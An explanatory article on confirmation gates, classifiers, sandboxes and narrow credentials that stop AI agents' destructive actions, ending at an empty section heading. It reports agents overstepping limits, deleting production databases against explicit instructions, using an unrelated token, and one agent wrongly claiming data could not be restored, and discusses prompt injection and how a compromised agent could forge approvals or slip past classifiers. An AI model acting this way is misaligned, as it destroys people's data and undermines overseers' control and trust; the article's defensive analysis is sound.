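# Human confirmation before destructive actions by AI agents

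## What a confirmation gate is

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which are programs that read files, send email, run commands or change cloud account settings. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, a structured request containing the tool's name and arguments, and the software around the model carries it out. A confirmation gate is a point where that software holds a call until an approver, usually a person and sometimes another model, allows or refuses it. Developers place gates mainly in front of destructive actions, which are difficult or impossible to fully undo. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of defences for agents, compares 15 systems that have such a step. In most of them, the user allows or refuses one command or call at a time.

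### One tool call, from request to release

Suppose a company asks an agent to lower its cloud storage bill. The agent lists the company's storage buckets (named containers for files on Amazon's S3 service), finds one called `reports-archive` that looks unused, and writes a call to the tool `delete_bucket` with that name. The call passes through the five parts of a gate: a triggering rule, a hold, an approval card, an answer and a release.

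The rule determines whether this call needs approval. In Strands Agents' *Human in the Loop*, the guide to a toolkit for building agents, the developer lists the tools that may run freely, and every other tool waits for approval. Symfony's *Human-in-the-Loop Tool Confirmation*, a guide for a web programming framework, uses a policy with three possible results (allow, deny or ask the user). Its sample policy lets a tool run when the tool's name contains a word such as "read" or "list", and asks about the rest. Both rules would stop `delete_bucket`, but they might stop it too late. Amazon deletes only empty buckets, and AWS's *Emptying a general purpose bucket* warns that emptying one is irreversible, so a rule that covers only the deletion would trigger after the files were gone. The rule has to cover the step that causes the loss, and a tool's name does not always show which step that is.

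Either fixed logic or a model can apply the rule that determines which requests need human approval. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends fixed logic. A model that reads the same untrusted content as the agent could be misled into rating a dangerous request as harmless, and the approver would never see it.

The gate then holds the action until it receives an answer. Strands Agents interrupts the run just before the tool call, and the run resumes only when the surrounding program supplies an answer. In one arrangement AWS describes, the workflow issues a token and pauses until a separate approval application, which has the necessary credentials, reports the reviewer's decision with that token. A hold also needs a deadline, because without one the agent stalls whenever the reviewer is away. AWS advises passing the request to a second reviewer or, typically,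 blocking the operation when time runs out.

While the call waits, the approver sees an approval card. The simplest card shows the tool's name, its arguments and a yes-or-no question, which is what both Strands Agents and Symfony print by default. For the bucket, it would show `delete_bucket`, `reports-archive` and a yes-or-no choice. This describes the call accurately, but to judge the consequences the approver would also need to know how many files are in the bucket and which programs still depend on it. AWS lists showing only the proposed action as a common mistake, and recommends including the agent's reasoning, the data behind it and the possible consequences. How the card is written matters as much as what it contains. With trusted rendering, code that the agent cannot influence builds the card from the call itself; otherwise the approver may be reading the agent's own description of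 what it is about to do.

Some systems in the survey let the approver do more than answer yes or no, such as edit the arguments before approving or attach comments. Many also offer a standing approval, which covers later, similar actions. In Strands Agents, if a developer has enabled the trust option, an approver can have the software remember an approval for the session, and later calls to the same tool then skip the prompt. Someone who meant to approve only a call on `reports-archive` would also have approved calls on every other bucket, unless the developer had marked the tool as one that always prompts. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a narrower version. Anthropic says its "don't ask again" option appears only when the prompt can show everything the option would allow. AWS recommends limiting each standing approval to a specific command, parameter shape or resource, and either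 excluding higher-risk operations or having someone reconfirm them at intervals.

The last step is the release, in which the software runs the call if the approver said yes and cancels it if they said no. Symfony also returns the reason for a refusal to the model, which can then look for another way to do the task. The call that runs must be the one the approver saw, a property called binding. For example, an approval for `reports-archive` must not release a call that names a different bucket. A record should remain afterwards, and AWS lists its contents as the reviewer's identity, the times of notification and response, the operation and the decision.

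### An instruction to ask, and a component that refuses

A simpler alternative is for the developer or user to write "ask before you delete anything" into the agent's instructions. *Designing for Doubt* (2026), a paper on when agents should stop, describes this as the most natural first approach and as sufficient for many routine, low-stakes uses.

An instruction is only text in the model's context window, the material from which the model produces its next step, along with the user's messages, the files it has read and the results of earlier calls. The instruction can drop out of that window. Summer Yue's agent lost her instruction to wait and deleted email, by her own account in Willison (2026). Even when the instruction remains, the model may follow other text instead. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) tested agents whose memory systems still supplied permissions that someone had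 since withdrawn. Even with an explicit prohibition in the prompt, the agents chose the forbidden action in 12.9% of trials. Most of those failures came from one scenario, the deletion of backups, where the rate was 46.1%; across the other four it was 4.6%. Unusually, the backup rule allowed an exception with written approval from the chief information security officer, and the withdrawn text included a statement that it took precedence. The results don't show which of these caused the failures, so 46.1% is not a general rate for deletions, but they do show how badly a written prohibition can fail under unfavourable conditions.

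The alternative is an enforcement point, a component that can refuse to carry out the action whatever the agent does. Anthropic tells Claude Code users that the program, not the model, enforces permission rules, and that instructions only shape what the model attempts. The difference is greatest when the agent makes a mistake. An agent that has misclassified `reports-archive` as leftover test data may see no reason to ask for confirmation. The enforcement point refuses any `delete_bucket` call that lacks an approval, however the agent has classified the data.

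*Designing for Doubt* compared the two arrangements in 144 simulated scenarios from personnel administration and computer operations, using seven models, among them GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.6. In 120 of the scenarios, the agent should have stopped because something was missing, such as a required detail or the user's authorisation. With only a written policy, the agents stopped in 63% to 83% of these cases, depending on the model. With an external check on each tool call after it left the model, they stopped in 87.5% to 91%. The written policy could also stop agents from doing what they should. In the 24 scenarios where the user had explicitly authorised the action, GPT-4o completed 79% with no safety policy, 4% with the written policy and 92% with the external check. Under the written policy, it kept asking for confirmation it already had. However, GPT-5.4-mini and two Gemini models became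 more usable with the written policy, and 24 scenarios is a small sample. The check on authorisation was itself a model, so the experiment provides evidence about where to put the check but not about human approvers.

*AIRGuard* (2026) reports a similar gap for deliberate attacks on agents. A safety policy written into the prompt lowered the share of successful attacks from 22% to 17%. The full guard, which inspects each tool call before it takes effect, lowered it to 4% but also blocked some legitimate work.

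An enforcement point controls only the calls that pass through it. If the agent also holds a credential that lets it delete the bucket another way, it can bypass the gate on `delete_bucket`. Anthropic similarly cautions that rules matching the wording of a command cover the form the agent usually writes but are not a security boundary around the program, so a limit that must hold needs a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts access to files and the network however the command is worded.

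### Why some actions are hard to undo

Deleted data can be recovered only if someone copied it beforehand. Amazon cannot restore a deleted bucket, according to AWS's *Deleting a general purpose bucket*. The bucket in the example, `reports-archive`, is in Amazon's shared namespace, where names are unique across all customers. Once the name is free, another customer can take it and may then receive requests that the company's programs still send to the old bucket. Even with a perfect backup, the company might then be unable to put the files back where its programs look for them.

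After a message is sent, other people have the copies that matter. The sender can write a correction or ask the recipients to delete the message, but they may already have read it. If it contained a password or a customer's records, the sender has to treat them as public.

Rotating a key is a less obvious case because it is good practice. A key is a secret that one program presents to another to get access, and rotating it means issuing a new key and cancelling the old one. Any service that still uses the old key will fail until someone gives it the new one. Restoring the old key is often impossible once the issuer has cancelled it, and unwise if the rotation followed a leak. To repair the damage, someone must find every service that used the old key, including any that run only at the end of the month and will not fail until then.

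Changes to infrastructure (servers, networks, databases, access settings) can have lasting effects, even though they look the most reversible of the four. An engineer can often restore an old setting, but that does not recover the orders customers could not place while the service was down. A change to a database's structure may also have discarded a column of data or let in thousands of new records that do not fit the old structure. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an internal incident log that includes attempted migrations (structural changes of this kind) against a production database.

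How destructive an action is thus depends on circumstances that the call may not show. Deleting an empty test bucket does no harm, but the same call with a different bucket name can end a business relationship.

### Why an agent takes a dangerous action

Anthropic distinguishes four causes in the same article. It discusses overeager behaviour the most, in which the agent understands the user's goal and tries to help but goes beyond what the user would approve. In one case, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a code project). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected a group by pattern and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

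In an honest mistake, the agent misjudges how far an action reaches. For example, it treats a shared resource as a test resource, or somebody else's branch as its own. In one incident that was at least partly an honest mistake, a user said "cancel my job," and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name on a computing cluster without knowing whether it was the user's.

In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in a file, a web page or a tool's output, and the agent reads them and works on the attacker's task instead of the user's. The remaining cause is a misaligned model, which pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote in the article that it did not see this in practice at the time, though it tests each model for it.

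Anthropic's remedy in all four cases is to block the action, but some cases can be harder for the approver to catch. An overeager or mistaken agent generally has no reason to disguise what it is doing, so a person who knows the environment has a fair chance of spotting the error. An agent that is under an attacker's influence or has aims of its own may describe the deletion misleadingly. If it can write to the channel on which the approval arrives, it may also be able to supply the approval itself.

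### Four ideas from computer security

Designers who worry about that possibility borrow methods from document signing and account login. One uses a digest, which is a short fingerprint of a piece of data. NIST, the US standards institute, notes that changing a single bit gives a completely different digest. A gate can compute the digest of the held call and compute it again just before release. If one letter of the bucket's name has changed, the digests will not match and the gate can refuse to release the call.

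Unlike a plain "yes" in a chat window, a digital signature shows who vouched for some data, shows that nobody has altered it since, and, if properly implemented, prevents the signer from denying the signature later. NIST's glossary entry *digital signature* calls this last property non-repudiation. The signer uses a secret private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

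A passkey is an everyday use of such a pair of keys. The private key stays on the user's side, and the user unlocks it with a fingerprint, a face scan or a PIN. At login the website sends a challenge, which is a fresh piece of data. CPO Magazine's *passkey authentication and its relevant authentication standards* explains that only the private key can answer the challenge, and that the server needs only the public key to check the answer. Some passkeys never leave one device, while others synchronise across all of a user's devices. FIDO Alliance's *Passkeys* treats this distinction as important for users who need the highest assurance. Passkeys were designed for logging in, but the challenge can also carry the digest of a tool call, so that the user approves only that call with their fingerprint.

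In out-of-band approval, the owner answers over a channel or device that the agent can neither read nor write, such as the owner's phone when the agent runs on a laptop. The idea comes from login security, where NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* calls for a device that the user controls and an independent second channel, and rules out email. The separate channel kept attackers from answering requests themselves, but they learned to send request after request until a user carelessly approved one to make them stop. NIST therefore no longer accepts the variant in which the user compares two codes and taps "approve", and the user must now carry a code from one channel to the other.

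### Three views of the pause

Some hold that an agent should stop for a person's approval before every consequential action. AWS comes close to this position, but it reserves the pause for riskier operations and warns that sending everything to reviewers leads them to approve requests without real review. Others, including Anthropic in its case for auto mode, would interrupt people rarely, because frequent requests wear down their attention (approval fatigue), and would rely mostly on automatic checks, limited permissions and the ability to undo actions. According to *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026), however often the agent asks, an approval counts only if a compromised agent could not have produced it and it is bound to exactly the action that then runs.

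## The case for asking a person before every consequential action

The first reason to ask is that a user's request contains little information. "Fix this bug" does not tell an agent which files it may delete along the way. Wang, Li and Tian argue in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* that some of the missing information exists only in the user's head, so even a more capable model could not supply it. For instance, whether a company can spare the bucket `reports-archive` may depend on a promise that somebody made to an auditor and never wrote down. They cite an experiment in which agents with underspecified programming tasks did up to 74% better when they could ask the user questions, though these were questions about the task, not requests for permission.

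Wang, Li and Tian also doubt that a second model could take the user's place. Text that misleads the agent may also mislead the model checking it, and that model has to infer what the user wants, whereas the user can state it. But instead of answering a prompt, the user can state it in a written rule, such as "read only the files in this folder", which interrupts nobody. An answer to a prompt shows what the user wants only if the user has read the prompt. Wang, Li and Tian accept this. They hold that people must take part in security decisions, but they find today's approval prompts a heavy burden and would reserve them for actions with a high estimated risk.

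A second argument is that a pause can cost less than the harm it prevents. Suppose that a share *p* of the calls a gate holds are harmful, each harmful call would cost *L*, the approver refuses a harmful call with probability *r*, and each pause costs *c*. If we ignore harmless calls that the approver wrongly refuses, asking is worthwhile when *p* × *r* × *L* is greater than *c*. With invented figures, if one deletion in 10,000 is a mistake costing $500,000, the expected loss is $50 per deletion, so a $5 pause is well worth it if the approver catches every mistake. When no backup exists, the loss can be far larger than the cost of the delay, and a small company may not survive it. But an approver may miss some mistakes, and a lower *r* reduces the benefit of asking as much as a proportionally lower *L* does.

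Human confirmation also gives an organisation someone to hold responsible, since it can ask a named employee why they approved a deletion but cannot discipline an agent. AWS treats the approval log as evidence for compliance, and lets organisations require several reviewers for the riskiest operations. Holding the approver responsible is fair only if they could have known better. If the approval card showed only an identifier and two buttons, the log mainly shifts blame from the company that built the agent to the customer who clicked.

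### What the guidance asks for

Few of the organisations that recommend human approval want it before every action. AWS's baseline lets an agent read without asking, requires one reviewer to approve each low-risk change, and requires stricter approval for deletions, payments and messages to outsiders. An agent therefore needs a person's consent to change anything, unless a standing approval covers the change.

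OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software security risks, is less specific about the threshold. Its *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* attributes damaging actions by agents to unnecessary functions, unnecessary permissions or too much autonomy. Its example of too much autonomy is a tool that deletes a user's documents without confirmation. OWASP recommends human approval for high-impact actions, and Google's *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities* gives Android developers the same advice. But approval is only one of OWASP's remedies. For an assistant that summarises email, OWASP suggests that the user review and send every draft. It also suggests giving the assistant read-only access to the mailbox, so that it could not take any action that needs approval.

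OWASP also wants the systems that receive an agent's requests to check each one against policy, so that a model does not make the decision. Human approval can be built into either those systems or the agent's tool.

Some developers have built this view into their agents. *SemaClaw* (2026) describes a personal agent that pauses at the tool call and sends the user the tool's name, its arguments and the reason for the call. The session persists however long the user takes to answer. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform for scientific computing on which, by default, the agent edits files freely inside the user's project but always asks before it submits a workflow. It asks even if the user has switched off confirmation for routine commands. It also asks before it writes elsewhere in the user's home directory, because such a write could change the agent's own permission settings. An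 action that destroys nothing can therefore still be consequential if it weakens later confirmation checks.

Agents that operate a whole computer have similar prompts. According to Wang, Li and Tian, Manus, which works on a cloud virtual machine, asks before each terminal command, and ChatGPT asks before it calls an outside service through its Actions feature. By default, both prompts include almost no information about the action.

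### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

European law contains a duty of human oversight, but no general duty to ask a person before each action. Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk AI systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to trusting it too readily, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. A confirmation gate is one way to meet the duty, but monitoring and a stop button might be enough for some systems.

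The article comes closest to requiring human confirmation before an action in its rule on remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the Act allows exceptions in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

None of this applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). It moved the high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services. For systems built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). An agent that tidies a company's cloud storage would usually fall outside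 both groups, so Article 14 gives little direct support to a rule that such agents must ask for confirmation.

### How common approval prompts are

Wang, Li and Tian also cite industry practice as evidence, counting 15 of 21 production agent systems with at least one mechanism for approval while the agent runs. The count is less exact than it looks, because their table of those systems appears to name only 13 and omits Amazon's Bedrock Agents, although AWS documents a built-in user confirmation step for that product.

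The choice of systems matters more than a miscount of one or two. Wang, Li and Tian selected "widely used" platforms for coding, computer use and business, but gave no criterion for wide use. They relied on public documents up to April 2026 and counted a system if it offered approval at all. The 15 therefore include LangChain, a toolkit in which the developer has to add the approval step, and GitHub's Copilot CLI, which has a mode that skips every prompt. Approval prompts are common among well-known agents, but the count does not show how many users leave them switched on.

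The fact that so many companies have adopted confirmation prompts doesn't show that the prompts work. Companies can converge on a feature because it is quick to build or because it shifts responsibility to the user. Wang, Li and Tian call this convergence a natural experiment, but settling the question would require comparing the losses of users with and without the prompts. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Michael and Roesner compared five commercial agents and found that users often have to choose between burdensome manual approval and decisions by a model they can barely inspect.

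By default, Claude Code used to ask for approval before every file write and shell command, a setting that Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* called "purposefully conservative". In August 2026, Anthropic replaced this default on most of its subscription plans with a mode in which a model makes most of these decisions (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*).

### The Replit database, July 2025

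Advocates of asking can point to losses that are more concrete than the survey. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with the coding agent from Replit, a company that hosts programming tools. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes the software. He had also told the agent to show him all proposed changes before making them, according to SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025). The agent nevertheless deleted the production database, which held the live data. The Japanese outlet @IT reports in *「11回止めたのに本番DBが消えた」* (2026) that more than 1,200 records were lost and that Lemkin had told the agent 11 times not to make changes.

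The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the database. In posts that LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* reproduces, he reported that Replit's rollback function had worked. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) describes the recovery as manual, but in both accounts he got the data back.

Lemkin had asked for exactly the pause this view recommends, but his request was only text in a conversation, and nothing between the agent and the live database enforced it. Wang, Li and Tian attribute the loss to an overly broad configuration, which gave the agent write access to production during development work.

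Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. NDTV reported that he promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. Fortune lists the company's changes as automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback, and a planning-only mode in which users can work with the agent without risk to live code. These changes mostly keep live data out of the agent's reach and make mistakes easier to reverse. The planning mode also keeps the agent from acting while the user is still deciding, but none of the announced changes makes the agent ask before a deletion.

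### The PocketOS volume, April 2026

On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs bookings, payments and vehicle tracking for car-rental firms. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the company's founder, Crane, describes the incident in detail. The agent, part of the code editor Cursor, ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it found that its credentials did not match. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems.

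For this it needed an API token, a secret that authorises requests to Railway, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it could also delete storage. In nine seconds, one request deleted the volume and the backups that Railway kept in it. The most recent other copy was three months old. The next morning people came to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their records from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

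When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had broken a rule against destructive commands the user had not requested. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, but Crane confirms that the project had such rules. Like Lemkin's, they were instructions to the agent and could not block a command.

Either Cursor or Railway could have asked for a person's approval before the deletion. Cursor could have held the command before it left Crane's machine. It advertises guardrails for this purpose, though Crane does not say whether he had set the editor to ask before running commands. Railway could have held the request when it arrived, which is where OWASP would put the authorization check. Requiring confirmation there would also have covered an agent that reached Railway through another program. Crane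 considers Railway's failure arguably the worse one, because its interface accepted the deletion without confirmation and its tokens could not be limited to particular operations.

Railway later restored the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. Railway already waited 48 hours before carrying out a deletion that a customer requested on its website, but not one that a program requested. daily.dev's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a summary of Railway's post, reports that the delay now covers both and that Railway is making it easier to limit what a token can do.

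Crane had instead asked for a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself. His examples included typing the volume's name and answering a text message. Typing the name would not meet his own condition, since an agent that can send the deletion request can also send the name.

### A test folder that led to live files, September 2026

A third case is less well documented because it rests on one developer's Reddit post, which has since disappeared. The developer had asked Claude Code to repair a set of programs for analysing stock options. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, he told the agent to work on copies and leave the originals alone. One job was to rebuild a test copy of the project. The old copy contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary Windows folders but point to another location, in this case the developer's live files.

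The agent wrote a script to delete the old copy. The script protected the junctions but not the folders beneath them, according to TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'*. It deleted 55,550 files in 103 seconds. About 7,300 belonged to the old copy, and the other 48,218 were live. It also destroyed the stored history the developer could have used to restore them, and he had no copy elsewhere. Neither article reports a recovery or any change by Anthropic. Neither establishes whether the developer had seen and approved the script, so the loss may have happened despite a confirmation step.

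### Whether a person would have refused

A confirmation step prevents a loss only if its rule pauses the harmful action, the approval request shows what is at stake, and the approver refuses. When an agent causes a loss without asking anyone, the loss does not show that a person would have refused.

Lemkin would probably have refused. He had just forbidden all changes, and he would have needed no technical detail to see that a confirmation card naming the production database contradicted that order.

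In the PocketOS case, whether a confirmation card would have helped depends largely on who wrote it. Crane had not asked for any deletion, so a request for one should have surprised him. But the agent's call identified the volume only by a string of characters, and the agent apparently took it for part of the test system. If the card had repeated that belief, Crane would have been asked to approve deleting a test volume to fix a test system, and he might well have agreed. A card built by Railway from its own records could have shown him that the volume held the production database and all its backups.

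The developer with the junctions might well have approved the script, since he wanted the test copy rebuilt and clearing out the old one was a reasonable step. The script mishandled folders inside a link, an error few people would notice in a prompt. He might have noticed a problem if the card had shown that the script would delete 55,550 files from a copy that held about 7,300.

We could not learn how often people refuse by collecting more incidents of this kind. A deletion that someone stops at the prompt rarely makes the news, so press reports miss most cases where confirmation works. They may also miss cases where it fails, because a loss that follows a careless click looks like the user's mistake rather than the agent's.

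Anthropic measured refusals directly by replacing one permission prompt in each tester's session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. At that rate, the expected saving from a pause in the earlier calculation falls from $50 to $6.80, barely more than the $5 the pause costs. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the automatic alternative, and its testers were not protecting their own company's data, so a person in Lemkin's position might do much better. Even at 13.6%, asking would be worthwhile before a deletion that could close the business, but it would be hard to justify for a routine change that someone can reverse in a minute.

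## The case for asking rarely: automatic checks, limited permissions and undo

The calculation in the previous section left out the effect of one request on the next. Someone who has just approved forty harmless commands will probably read the forty-first less carefully. A needless request therefore takes a few seconds and also lowers *r*, the probability that the approver refuses a harmful call, for the requests that follow. If attention falls fast enough, a gate that requires approval for every call will stop fewer harmful calls than one that requires it for only a few.

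The main argument for asking rarely is that people would get few enough requests to read each one properly, while automatic checks, limited permissions and undo would cover the other actions. These safeguards also work overnight, when an agent on a long task might otherwise wait hours for an answer.

Many users already avoid the prompts. Anthropic's August 2026 announcement reported that a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts, and that about half of the active command-line users had written rules, many of them very broad, that let some commands run without a prompt. Anthropic also found that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's requests, but this is weaker evidence because most of the requests were probably harmless. Without an automatic check, users who avoid the prompts would often have no check at all.

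The announcement also suggests that people pay more attention when asked to approve a whole plan than a single action. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, but only 3% of individual permission requests. A user may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach, but the rejections show that the same people will refuse when a request concerns the whole task and gives them something to disagree with.

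### A model in place of the approver

Fixed rules can do some of the approver's work, but it is hard to make requests rare without letting harmful actions through. Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, tested a program that inspects each command and prompts the user about any it cannot clear. Of 1,330 documented ways to misuse ordinary programs, 10% passed without a prompt, all of them through tools the program treated as trusted. The program would also have interrupted the user for 96% of 28,798 examples of everyday commands. A longer list of trusted tools would reduce the interruptions but let more misuse through.

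Claude Code's auto mode instead uses a model, called a classifier, to decide whether an action can go ahead, and the model can take the user's task into account. Anthropic released the mode as a research preview in March 2026 and made it generally available in July. Fixed rules still allow low-risk actions, such as reading a file, and the classifier judges the rest. It looks for actions that destroy data or send it outside, weaken security, rely on something the agent has no reason to trust, or bypass review on shared systems. When it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. If the blocks continue, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

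In one case inside Anthropic, after a report failed to upload to an internal drive, the agent tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do next. Publishing the report would have served the user's stated goal of sharing it, but would have made it visible to everyone.

Auto mode became the default on 14 August 2026 for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. At first, Enterprise customers and those who use Claude Code through cloud providers had to turn it on themselves. In an update dated 22 October, Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would make the same change on those three plans the next week. Many users now have to opt in if they want to approve each action themselves.

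### How often the classifier is wrong

Anthropic tested the full system on three sets of actions. The system blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls from employees' work. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to steal data and 17% of 52 real overeager actions. The overeager actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The set therefore excludes overeager actions that nobody noticed, and the classifier might do worse on those.

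In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as authorised by the user. For example, one user asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. In other cases it treated approval of one action as permission for a similar one. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewriting the classifier's instructions, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

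These misses support part of the case for asking. As Wang, Li and Tian argued, a model cannot infer what only the user knows from an ambiguous sentence. In these cases, the user had not consented to everything the action affected, and a short question could have obtained that consent.

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 calls, 10 of which are dangerous. At Anthropic's error rates, the system would block about 8 of the dangerous calls and let about 2 through. It would also block about 40 of the 9,990 harmless calls, so only about one in six blocked calls would be dangerous. But wrongly blocking a call usually does little harm, because the agent tries another approach.

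Anthropic could have made the system stricter by using only its fast first check, which missed 6.6% of the overeager actions but blocked 8.5% of ordinary calls. Over the same 10,000 calls, that check alone would let through one fewer dangerous action and wrongly block about 800 more harmless ones. That tradeoff is well worth making if the dangerous action would delete a company's only database, but not if it would ruin a scratch file.

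The 17% figure is also very uncertain because it represents about nine misses in 52 cases. Even if future cases were just like those 52, the system could miss anywhere from roughly 9% to 30% of dangerous calls, based on a standard 95% confidence interval. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent test that Weng cites, found that auto mode missed 81% of dangerous actions when requests deliberately left the target, reach or risk unclear. The paper attributes this result to a different workload and does not treat it as contradicting Anthropic's figure.

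### Compared with people, and under attack

The classifier can make mistakes and still do better than a distracted person. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while people blocked 13.6%. Replacing the human rate with auto mode's in the earlier calculation would raise the expected saving per deletion from $6.80 to $44.50.

The testers had refused only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode let through, so requiring approval from both would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943. A second look from someone who is already clicking through prompts adds almost nothing, although a person who saw only a few requests a week might do better.

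Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, at the level of deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions where users approved actions by hand and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment's because users chose their own mode, so those who approved by hand may have been doing riskier work, and because a model graded the harm.

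Outside companies have also attacked the system. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work, and Anthropic used the findings to strengthen the classifier. The share of attacks the classifier missed then fell from 12% to 7%, measured partly on attacks Anthropic had never seen. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injections, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models when they ran without permission checks, so the models' own resistance explains this result more than auto mode does.

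Anthropic describes auto mode as "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". When it made the mode the default, it still advised users to review high-stakes production changes themselves. That advice depends on users reading carefully, which most of the testers did not do. Asking rarely is partly an attempt to keep users reading carefully.

### Predicting what the user would allow

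Auto mode checks an action against the current conversation. Software could also learn from a user's earlier decisions and answer later requests the same way. Wu, Yang and colleagues tested this idea in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* for requests to share personal data, such as giving a travel-booking tool the user's passport number.

The researchers recruited 205 people in the United States and asked them to imagine training a personal assistant. Each person answered 20 permission questions in areas such as travel, health and finance, choosing to share always, share once, refuse once or refuse always. A quarter of the questions included data the task did not need, to test whether people would notice an overreaching request.

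No participant gave the appropriate answer for every kind of data, and sharing too much was substantially more common than sharing too little. When participants wrongly believed that the data was necessary, they shared it 78% of the time. They were more careful with sensitive items, and withheld their social security number in 46% of the cases where the task needed it.

Wu and colleagues then built a predictor that combined two methods. The first gave a language model a person's earlier answers and some facts about them, such as their age group and attitude to privacy. The second, collaborative filtering, used the answers of people with similar preferences. The combined predictor matched people's decisions 85.1% of the time, but it granted 15.2% of the requests that people had refused.

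The baseline for the headline accuracy is about 69%, because that share of the decisions in the data were grants and a program that always answered yes would have matched it. The predictor reached only 66.9% without any record of a person's earlier answers, and 77.7% with answers to between one and four earlier queries, so most of its value came from the person's earlier answers. The test included only "always" and "never" answers, which left out the cases where people wanted to decide again next time.

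When the predictor was limited to high-confidence predictions, its accuracy rose to 94.4%, but it covered only 25.9% of requests, so a user would still have to answer the other three-quarters. Accuracy also varied from person to person. The predictor was right about every decision for about one person in eight, but only 49% of the time for someone whose preferences changed sharply between areas.

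Even a perfect predictor of this kind would copy the user's mistakes. If someone habitually shares data that a task doesn't need, the software will learn to share it too. The study also doesn't directly cover destructive actions. A preference for sharing music history is fairly stable, but whether to approve a deletion depends on what the storage bucket contains at the time.

### Sandboxes and narrow credentials

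Both kinds of automatic approver sometimes allow an action they should have stopped, and a sandbox limits the resulting damage. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents, reports that Claude Code's sandbox isolates terminal commands from the wider file system and the network. The agent can write only to the folder where it started and its subfolders. Within those limits it can ask for confirmation less often, because a bad command can damage only what is in that folder.

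A sandbox does not protect files inside the permitted folder, so the agent can still destroy the only copy of someone's work if it is kept there. In the September case, where a test folder contained links to live files, a sandbox would have protected those files only if they lay outside the permitted folder and the sandbox had checked where each link led. Anthropic also describes sandboxing as safe but demanding to maintain. Each new capability needs configuration, and work that requires the network or the host computer cannot be done inside the sandbox.

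A sandbox on the user's machine cannot limit what a request does once it reaches another company, but the credential's permissions can. If the token in the PocketOS case had been able to manage only web domains, as Crane had intended, Railway would have refused the deletion without anyone having to intervene, regardless of the agent's assumptions about the volume.

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) applied this principle in *GoEX*, which describes a design for software that runs an agent's actions. The software supplies only the credentials for the service the task needs, so an agent that emails a lunch invitation gets access to the email account and not to the bank. They also propose showing the model a dummy key so that it could not reveal the real one. This would prevent leaks, but a harmful call made with the real key would still have all of that key's powers.

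Choosing the smallest sufficient set of permissions is difficult. A model can propose a set for any task but may get it wrong. Having a person set the permissions in advance gives a stronger guarantee, but that person has to foresee what the agent will need. Patil and colleagues leave the best combination of the two as an open question. Some tasks require a dangerous permission. An agent that clears out unused storage must be able to delete something, but its credential could be limited to buckets that the company has marked as disposable. The agent then couldn't delete `reports-archive` unless someone had marked that bucket as disposable by mistake.

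### Making deletion reversible

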